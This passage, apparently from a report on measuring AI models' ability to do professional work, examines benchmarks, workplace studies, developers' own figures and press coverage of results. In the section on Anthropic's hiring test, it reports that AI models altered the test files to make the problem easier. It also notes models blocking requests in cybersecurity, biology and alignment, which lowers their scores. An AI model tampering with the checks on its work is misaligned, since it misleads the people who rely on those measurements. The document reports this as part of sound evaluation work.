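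The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard for such arrangements, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for a tester's independence, access to the model and openness in reporting. The standard does not cover the quality of the test, so a tester that meets it could still choose bad tasks.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, proposes audits in which outsiders use a developer's non-public information to check its claims about safety and security. The proposal has four levels of assurance, depending on how deep the audit goes. Although AVERI did not design the scheme for claims about how well a model does the work of lawyers or accountants, such an audit could show how many runs the developer made and which results it left out, which re-running the test cannot.

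### A hiring test that anyone can take

Anthropic made one claim about an occupation that the public could later partly check. The company gives a take-home test to applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making AI software run faster. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it announced that the model had scored higher within the two-hour limit than any human candidate ever had. In a footnote, it said that this score came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. In Claude Code, without a time limit, the model had only matched the best candidate.

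In January 2026 Anthropic published the original test. The task is to speed up a program for a simulated chip, and the score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Anthropic also published some of its own results, including two for Opus 4.5. The model reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, about as good as the best human result in two hours, and 1,579 cycles in two hours with the system that selects among attempts. Anyone with access to the model could now try to reproduce both figures.

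With the release, Anthropic also narrowed its claim, acknowledging that the best human solution without a time limit was substantially faster than any of Claude's, though it did not say by how much. The candidates' scores remain private, so the comparison with "any human candidate" still depends on Anthropic's word. A speed test under time pressure covers a small part of an engineer's job, and Anthropic noted that it leaves out collaboration, communication and the instincts people develop over years.

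Testers need to look at how a result came about. Anthropic reported that none of the first day's public submissions below 1,300 cycles were valid, because in each case an AI model had altered the test files to make the problem easier. Solutions have also circulated online since the release, so a newer model's score would need a contamination check before it could be compared with Opus 4.5's.

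## Testing on new tasks and in real work

Anthropic published its hiring test, so solutions to it could circulate. Mazeika and colleagues reduced that risk for the Remote Labor Index by keeping 230 of its 240 freelance projects private. They released the other ten as examples and checked that web searches did not turn up any of the project descriptions.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The index's main score, the automation rate, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. The project counts in this table are worked out from the published percentages.

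| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, later 15.8% | 35 of 218, later 38 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 of 240 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 of 240 |
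| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

At launch, the leading agent, Manus, completed six projects successfully, one more than either Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so Manus automated 1.2% of the work by value. They cost clients about $290 each, roughly half the average.

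Scale Labs, which co-created the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and runs its leaderboard, says that only the 230 private projects count towards official scores. But the percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230, so the scores seem to include the ten public projects. A model trained on all ten could gain at most 4.2 percentage points.

The setup also changed. The budget at launch was $30 per project. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable until the first had fixed it. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from the new setup. Measuring how much would require running an old model in it, but the effect of a setup can be large. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through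 typed commands and two when it operated the screen.

The score also leaves out cost, which matters to a client who pays for failed attempts as well as accepted ones. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), compared with an average human price of about $600. The true cost was lower, because the Center set the cap so that most projects would finish below it.

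### Who graded the 41.3%

Human evaluators at Scale Labs graded the mid-2026 results. The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page whose benchmark table does not name the graders. The AI judge that the Center tried overrated newer models by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9, so if a similar judge had produced the 41.3%, human graders might have accepted only 14 to 18% of the projects.

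Human graders, rather than an automated judge, probably produced Fable 5.1's score of 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. In the table that reports the score, Anthropic marks a robotics test as "run internally" but not the Index, whose private projects belong to the Center and Scale. The score is also close to the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5, and a judge that inflated scores would probably have put it much higher. This evidence is indirect, so a journalist should ask Anthropic or Scale how the score was graded before printing it.

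If people did the grading, the improvement is real. With 240 projects, the standard error on the 41.3% score is about 3 points, and Fable 5.2 is 20 points ahead of the next-best model in the table. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and the other models at their highest available effort, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Fable 5.2.

The improvement is also uneven. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the gain on the index as large and important, but scores on several tests of office work barely rose. Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and 83% on OfficeQA, up from 6.4% and 80% for the best earlier Claude model. On BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, the score without tools rose from 49% to 75%. The index contains a lot of 3D, architecture and design work, so the jump from 21% to 41% may be stronger evidence of improvement in design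 and drafting than in accounting.

### Counting the missing projects

Fable 5's score changed from 16.1% to 15.8%, apparently because of missing data. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators could test only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 succeeded on about 35 of those 218, or 16.1%.

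That percentage assumes that Fable 5 would have done equally well on the 22 missing projects. A reader who doesn't want to assume anything can work out the worst and best cases. If a model succeeds on s of the n projects tested, and the full set has N projects, its full score must lie between

s / N and (s + N − n) / N

For Fable 5, the worst case is 35/240, or 14.6%, and the best case is 57/240, or 23.8%. Even the worst case is above Opus 4.8's 8.3%, so the missing projects could have changed the size of Fable 5's lead but not which model came first.

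The Center doesn't explain the newer figure of 15.8%. It matches 38 of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the evaluation once access returned and accepted three of the 22.

In November, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, counting partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model answered.

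OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra's score was the 73.1% on the public leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about 72.8%. Giving Fable 5.2 full marks on the nine excluded tasks would raise its score to 74.8%, and giving it zero would lower it to 67.4%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead would be between 3.5 and 10.9 points.

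### Why GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on another

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval in April 2026 and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index a few months later. The difference must come from the tasks, the files, the standard of acceptance or the grading. The setup can't explain it, since the Center gave GPT-5.5 a long time limit, professional software and an AI critic.

GDPval's tasks come from office occupations and include the facts the model needs. The index's tasks include animating an advertisement, modelling a ring and turning a scanned plan into a furnished bathroom. Mazeika and colleagues found that the first agents' successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, and code for interactive charts. Report writing and charts are close to what GDPval tests.

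The index's projects are also longer, but length does not seem to be the reason, because success rates did not fall with project length. According to the Center, for example, models still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

File types probably matter a great deal. A GDPval deliverable is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while the index calls for dozens of formats, including video, audio and CAD files. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations of the launch agents and found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. They attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work, particularly when that requires viewing a building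 from several angles or playing a game. Models can check a memo more easily than a video.

The index's acceptance standard looks very different from GDPval's, and is partly easier for a model to meet. On GDPval, slightly worse work loses. Evaluators for the index ask whether a reasonable client would accept the work as fulfilling the brief as well as the professional's did, and reject it for quality only if it is significantly worse. Some of the work that GDPval's experts called "acceptable but subpar" might therefore pass on the index. But a single serious flaw, such as a wrong dimension on a floor plan, is enough to fail a project on the index, whereas a flawed GDPval deliverable can still win if the human one is duller or harder to read. The difference in standards alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 points.

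The grading procedures differ too. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison, and OpenAI averaged their verdicts. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20, and the majority of three decided. Majority voting pushes low scores lower. If three graders each had an independent 15% chance of accepting every deliverable, a majority would accept only

3 × 0.15² − 2 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.061

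or 6.1%. But graders who were that divided would agree with one another only about 75% of the time, and Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement at launch.

The 94.4% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks next to GDPval's 70.8%, because two graders who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree 94% of the time. But such graders would rarely accept the same deliverables, so a majority of three would accept only about 0.3%, whereas the evaluators accepted 1.7% on average across the six launch agents. The evaluators therefore recognised the same few successes, and the majority vote can explain only a small part of the gap.

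Differences in tasks and file types probably account for most of the gap. Someone could test this by having one group of graders apply the index's standard to a sample of GDPval deliverables and GDPval's standard to the index's document projects. Until then, neither number can substitute for the other, so the 84.9% would be of little use to an architecture firm, as would the 6.3% to a publisher considering GPT-5.5 for reports.

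### Tests built to be hard

When SemiAnalysis launched GDPx in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Kan and colleagues list 206 tasks, so the standard error on the top score is about 2.3 points, and the order of the first two models could easily be due to chance. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was in first place, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the model as bad at software engineering.

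Almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. The 11 fields average about 19 tasks each. A model that fails every task in a field of 19 could still have a true success rate as high as 15% on tasks of that kind, because a model with that rate would fail all 19 about once in 20 tries.

Scores near zero also raise the question of whether the tasks are hard for the right reasons. Kan and colleagues say many popular benchmarks include unfair tasks, and that they went to specialist companies to avoid this. The best evidence that the tasks are fair would be a score from qualified lawyers or analysts working under the same conditions. Kan and colleagues also warn that safeguards lower the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the models sometimes block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They publish a separate ranking without those three fields.

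The difficulty of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* is closer to that of office work. It has 91 private tasks in four projects, each of which simulates several weeks of work in a field such as data science, product management or corporate strategy. The model has to search thousands of files, and some requirements are hidden across several of them. But the model starts each task without the work it submitted for the previous week, so the benchmark doesn't test how it deals with its own earlier mistakes.

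Graders check each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, then compare it with another model's for analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the three into an Elo rating. Anthropic's table has both the share of criteria passed and the rating:

| Model | Criteria passed | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1,785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1,611 |
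| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1,669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1,569 |

Opus 5.5 meets fewer criteria than Gemini 4 Carbon, yet its rating is 189 points higher, presumably because graders preferred its analysis or presentation. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the December leaderboard at 1,811, although its margin of error overlaps with that of Opus 5.5. None of these figures compares a model with a person. A client may also reject a memo that fails a single important criterion.

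Organizations that make hard tests also have an interest in the results. GDPx's partners include start-ups that build training environments for AI, and a field in which every model scores zero helps such companies advertise training material for that field. SemiAnalysis published its results behind a partial paywall, and a striking number helps it sell subscriptions. Scale AI sells training data, so it benefits from low scores. The Center for AI Safety benefits when the automation rate rises quickly, because this draws attention to its warnings about AI and helps those who want politicians to act. These interests are no reason to doubt the individual verdicts, but they can influence which tasks the designers keep and which number they put in the headline.

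### Trying the models on one's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the context themselves, and their results were judged by the standards applied to people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% of the points on the rubric.

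A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. A score of 65% is a big improvement on an earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho to automate his own job, which failed on every task. But if a model earned two thirds of the points on every assignment, a manager would still have to finish each one.

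This design suits an employer better than any public benchmark because it uses the tasks the employer would hand over. The people who set the standard also do the jobs themselves, so they have expert knowledge and a reason to be strict. The design's weakness is that it covers one small research organisation whose staff know AI well.

### What workplace studies can confirm

Studies of people at work measure the results of using a model, and those results depend on the staff and the organisation as well as the model. The best evidence comes from programming, where software records most of the work automatically.

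*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This supports the claim that AI-assisted code can meet a working firm's standards. It can't confirm that developers did twice as much useful work, because they could have split their changes into smaller pull requests to reach the target. The study also doesn't show what the model could have done without the developers.

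Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the process. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be true. Suppose writing code takes a share c of the time needed for a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

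1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

which equals 1.3 when c is about 36%. Even if code took no time at all to write, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The real mechanism may be different, since more coding activity isn't necessarily faster coding. But a model can deserve a high score on a coding test and still change a company's output only modestly. The study is therefore no evidence against the score, and the score is no evidence of what the company will gain.

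*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, which makes it easier to tell whether AI caused a difference in speed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

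METR ran a second trial with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because some developers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and many withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI likely helps most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

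The first trial showed that tools built on models with good coding scores could slow down experts on familiar code. It did not show that the scores were wrong, because a benchmark task has a fixed description and an automatic check, whereas these developers had years of knowledge that the model lacked and high standards for the code they would accept. The models in the trial are very old by late 2026. Its most durable finding is that developers thought they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost 19%, which is a reason to doubt any figure based on asking staff how much AI helps them.

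### Developers' figures about their own staff

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The two figures are hard to reconcile if Claude writes exactly 90% of the code. An engineer who now contributes 45 times as much as in 2024 would be writing 4.5 times their entire 2024 contribution by hand, which few people could do. If engineers write no more by hand than they did in 2024, Claude's share must be at least 1 − 1/45, or about 98%, which is consistent with "more than 90%". Alternatively, the two figures may measure different things, such as the number of changes and the amount of code.

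The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure the share of work it does. If an engineer writes as much code as before and Claude adds nine times that amount, Claude's share of the code is 90%, even though the engineer has handed over none of the old job. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line, and the 90% figure leaves out that work.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to an occupation-level result because it covers a whole kind of work. But the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is a matter of judgement. The models may credit the AI that wrote the code over the person who had the idea, because the record includes the code but not the conversation where the idea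 came up.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's outside assessment that AI makes Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. If Claude did 26% of the work and needed no human time for it, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach 1.9, people would have to do the other 74% about 1.4 times as fast with Claude's help. That is plausible, so the two estimates are compatible. Because they measure different things, neither confirms the other.

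OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) includes results on tests made from its own staff's work. One test used code changes that OpenAI employees had made. Another used 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored 2% on these problems, which must be an average over several attempts, since solving one problem out of 20 would give 5%. OpenAI ran both as safety tests, in which a low score suggests less risk.

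OpenAI's latest internal test, GDPval v2, draws on longer projects in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. That figure only compares two OpenAI models, so outsiders can't tell from it how often GPT-6.2 Astra matches a professional.

To check figures like these, an outsider would need more than a description of the method:

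- a definition of a contribution, including whether automatically generated files count and whether code deleted a month later does
- the same measure for every month since before staff used AI, so that a change in the counting rule would show up as a jump
- a random sample of finished work, with the instructions and corrections that people gave along the way
- the tasks themselves, held by an outside tester if they are confidential, and the scores of employees who hadn't seen them before

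The random sample would take little work. An auditor could draw 200 pieces of research work from August and have two outside engineers decide, without seeing the model's ratings, whether Claude or a person had led each one. If they put Claude's share at 26%, the standard error would be about 3 points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 15%. The engineers would have to sign a confidentiality agreement and spend some weeks inside the company, and Anthropic would have to agree in advance that they could publish whatever share they found.

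## Reporting a result without misleading the public

Most people learn about an occupation-level result from a headline and a few sentences, so what they believe depends on which caveats the journalist kept. The coverage of GDPval in September 2025 is easy to check for missing caveats, because OpenAI published the test's limits along with the scores.

### How the press covered GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues list several limits. The two that matter most to people wondering about their own jobs are that the model was given all the information it needed and didn't have to interact with anyone.

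The Decoder reported that each model got only one attempt. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explained that the models succeeded when they were given the brief, the data and the requirements, and added that they seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on relationships and on working out what a client really wants. This guess is sensible, but GDPval can't confirm it because its tasks leave out that kind of work. Neither Axios nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* mentioned the single attempt or the supplied context.

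Axios correctly reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, but overstated other results. It called GPT-5 a close second, although it was almost nine points behind, and wrote that models can complete the tasks "better, cheaper and faster", although even the best model lost more than half its comparisons. Axios also quoted OpenAI as saying that the rate of improvement was "super-linear", but Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as roughly linear, and OpenAI described a clear linear trend in its launch post. The quote probably comes from a draft that reporters received in advance, which would also explain why some outlets printed scores a point or two too high.

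Gizmodo reported that Claude won or tied 81% of comparisons for counter and rental clerks and 2% for audio and video technicians. Each figure is based on five tasks. If Claude's true rate were 47.6% in all 44 occupations and each task were either a win or a loss, it would be expected to lose all five tasks in one or two occupations by chance. Claude may well be bad at audio and video work, but readers needed to know how little evidence there was.

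### A hundred times faster and cheaper

OpenAI's launch post claimed hundredfold gains in speed and cost, and warned directly afterwards that the figures leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and integration. The Decoder kept the caveat in the same sentence as the claim, and Axios put it directly below. Gizmodo repeated the claim without the caveat. Marketing AI Institute used "100X Faster and 100X Cheaper" as a subheading.

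Patwardhan and colleagues published figures both for the model alone and for an expert who checks its work and redoes what isn't good enough.

| Model | Faster, model alone | Faster, with checking and redoing | Cheaper, model alone | Cheaper, with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
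| GPT-5 | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

"Roughly 100x" is therefore fair for GPT-5's running time but understates the savings on its fees. A reader who chose a model by speed and fees alone would have picked GPT-4o, the fastest and cheapest of the four. Its output was so often unusable that it is the only one that would have made the expert slower and the work more expensive.

The four models with cost estimates are all from OpenAI, because Patwardhan and colleagues could not get estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok. Anyone who wrote that AI matched experts nearly half the time at a hundredth of the cost was combining Claude's quality results with OpenAI's cost estimates.

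The saving shrinks so much because checking and redoing GPT-5's work cost far more than running it. An expert's time on the average task is worth $361, and running GPT-5 on it costs about 76 cents. Checking the result costs $86. GPT-5's work falls short 61% of the time, so redoing it adds an average of 0.61 × $361, or about $220. The total is about $307, and would be about $306 if GPT-5 were free.

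Even a model whose work was always good enough would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if the check took 109 minutes. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to gather the files, write the request and fit the finished work into a company's systems.

Some omissions understate the model's benefit. Companies also check people's work, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not count that time. If every human deliverable also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speedup would rise from 1.12 to about 1.2. If the expert kept asking for new versions until one was good enough, the speedup would reach 1.39 and costs would be 1.63 times lower. So a fair estimate in September 2025 was that experts using GPT-5 would work 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, and models that win more often would save more. A journalist with room for one sentence could have written that GPT-5 drafted the average task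 in under five minutes for less than a dollar, and that an expert then needed nearly two hours to check it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger public claim with less evidence about work. On 3 September 2026, he ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

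Brockman substantially qualified his claim that AGI has arrived. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report by The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler predicted that every headline would use the welcome line. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), accurately reports Brockman's opinion, but a reader could easily take it for a company finding.

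Outlets also changed OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) defined it as a system that can do *all* such work *as well as* or better than humans. That version covers more work but sets a lower standard, since matching a professional would count.

OpenAI's launch page offered little evidence for either version. The results tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so readers can't tell whether Astra's 50.0% on design tasks, for example, is above or below human level.

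The text outside the tables does compare Astra with people, most strongly in mathematics. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that bound to 186. This went beyond what specialists had achieved, but it is only one narrow kind of expert work. Harvey, a legal AI company, praised Astra for approaching legal work as a discerning lawyer would, but this is a customer's opinion without a score.

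OpenAI also quoted the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, on Astra's "human parity". The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. The result is impressive, but solving puzzles is not economically valuable work, and the foundation states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

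TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the launch materials had no GDPval score, and called the omission odd given a work-based definition of AGI. A GDPval score wouldn't have settled whether the model met that definition, but it would have been more relevant than anything in the tables.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, however, the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor on an "economically-weighted" set of paid-work tasks, presumably GDPval-AA. With that gap, judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time. Astra gained about as much on a test of longer office projects, so it had not become worse at work in general. But these mixed results don't support announcing a new era in professional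 work. OpenAI didn't show that Astra is better than most people at most desk jobs, though it may be.

### Errors in both directions

Favourable tables tend to overstate what a model can do, and on the day of the Astra launch the size of the overstatement changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. At 2:23 pm, the page listed Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. By 5:20 pm the listed rate was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again.

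Claude Fable 5.1's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and the page now shows 87.8% again. These percentages all match whole numbers out of 41, so the drop of almost ten points was four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, whose scores on a medical test went up. A reporter who copied the page at 5:20 pm would have published a hallucination rate half as high as the one OpenAI settled on. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that companies should report what changed when they revise a score. Until they do, a reporter should save a copy of the page and note the time.

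Selective reporting can also make AI look weaker than it is, partly because developers have models they haven't released. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it mentioned that it had further trained an experimental version of GPT-5, which did better on the test than the version customers could use. The gain may have been specific to GDPval, but OpenAI could already build a model that scored higher than the published 38.8%.

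Safeguards can hide what a model can do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI reports on its launch page for Astra that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, with its production safeguards removed. The version on sale at launch refused to write such attacks, so its score would have understated the model's ability.

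Old figures also understate what AI can do. A journalist who wrote in the spring of 2026 that the best AI matched professionals "just under half" the time was citing GDPval's first results, from September 2025. By the time the journalist wrote this, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%. The Remote Labor Index's first result, 2.5%, is just as out of date.

Headlines about scores of zero are the most likely to mislead. The zeros in law on GDPx came from tasks picked because models fail them, so "AI scores zero in law" would be false as a description of legal work in general. A zero on a pass-or-fail test also doesn't show how close the model came to passing. A model that gets nine tenths of every task right scores zero, the same as one that can't begin, but a small improvement can raise the first model's score a lot.

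A headline about a benchmark result has to name the model, because scores can differ widely between models. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September, and by November ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But Meta's freely available Muse Spark Open had scored 0.42% in October, so no single number would have been accurate for "AI" as a whole.

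### What people believe about AI and jobs

Branford and Kraft argue that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI is becoming more and more human-like. They support this by reasoning about who profits from such claims, without measurements of what people believe. Few studies have examined the link between benchmark results and beliefs about jobs. Researchers have tested related kinds of information and found mostly small effects.

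The closest experiment involved German tax advisers. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the official register between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked respondents how much of four occupations' core work could be automated, then showed a random subset the official estimates from a German government research institute. These are 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Each figure is the share of an occupation's core tasks that a machine could do, with every task counting equally.

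The advisers' own estimates had been much lower. After seeing the official estimates, they raised theirs, especially for the clerks and assistants. They also expected higher revenue and profit and planned more training, but they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, or their job advertisements. Even a score of 100% did not persuade them that they could do without clerks.

Forecasts seem to have even less effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly gave 2,440 US adults either no forecast or a forecast that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read the shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would come or on policies such as retraining and universal basic income.

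Indeed Hiring Lab measured how far people in Japan revised their estimates of how much work generative AI would replace within a year towards an expert forecast. They closed about 3% of the gap between their estimate and the forecast, so someone who started 20 percentage points below the forecast would have raised their estimate by about 0.6 points.

Workers may learn more from using AI than from reading about it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, workers estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Those who used AI at work estimated 25%, compared with 18% among those who did not, and ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points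 higher.

The link between using AI and fearing it held within broad occupational groups, though the survey can't prove that using AI causes the fear, because people whose jobs suit AI will use it more. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. So people's fears were greater than the measured effects on the labour market, and benchmark headlines did not clearly contribute to those fears.

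Another experiment suggests how a headline might mislead even a careful reader. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw one answer to a question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another question right. Their predictions were more accurate when the answer came from a human than when it came from a language model. The questions were narrow and the models are now old. But if the finding holds for work, readers may assume that a model that has only been shown to draft contracts well can also advise a client, because a person who drafts an excellent contract probably can.

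None of these experiments showed people a benchmark score, and none tested journalists, forecasters or officials. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of AI testing, includes news media that choose headlines about leaderboards, safety incidents and new regulation. It gives each topic a fixed weight and leaves to future work whether different coverage would change where developers invest. A direct test with the public would be cheap. Researchers could randomly show people either the headline "AI matches professionals 83% of the time" or a fuller version, then ask how much of a lawyer's work the model can do.

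### A model sentence

A fuller version for GPT-5.4 could read:

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that graders judged GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than an experienced professional's in 83.0% of comparisons. The comparisons came from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of self-contained computer tasks from 44 occupations. The model ran at a very high effort setting and had one attempt, with all the context supplied. The test did not cover physical work, dealing with clients or the time needed to check the results.

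A newspaper would want it shorter, but each part prevents a particular mistake.

| Part | In the example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | OpenAI, on its own test | Taking the result for an independent one |
| Tasks | Self-contained computer tasks from 44 occupations | Thinking that the model can do 83% of a job |
| Human comparison | As good as or better than an experienced professional's work | Reading ties as wins |
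| Settings | Very high effort, one attempt, context supplied | Expecting the same from a cheaper setting or a vague request |
| Date | March 2026 | Quoting an old score as the current one |
| Not tested | Physical work, clients, checking | Treating the score as a forecast of job losses |

If the developer hasn't disclosed one of these, the article should mention that too. In this case, OpenAI did not say who the graders were.

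A headline can't include every condition, but it has room for the most important one. Buntz (2026) gave both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results and the reason for the difference in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The Next Web initially compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses, and later acknowledged this in print.

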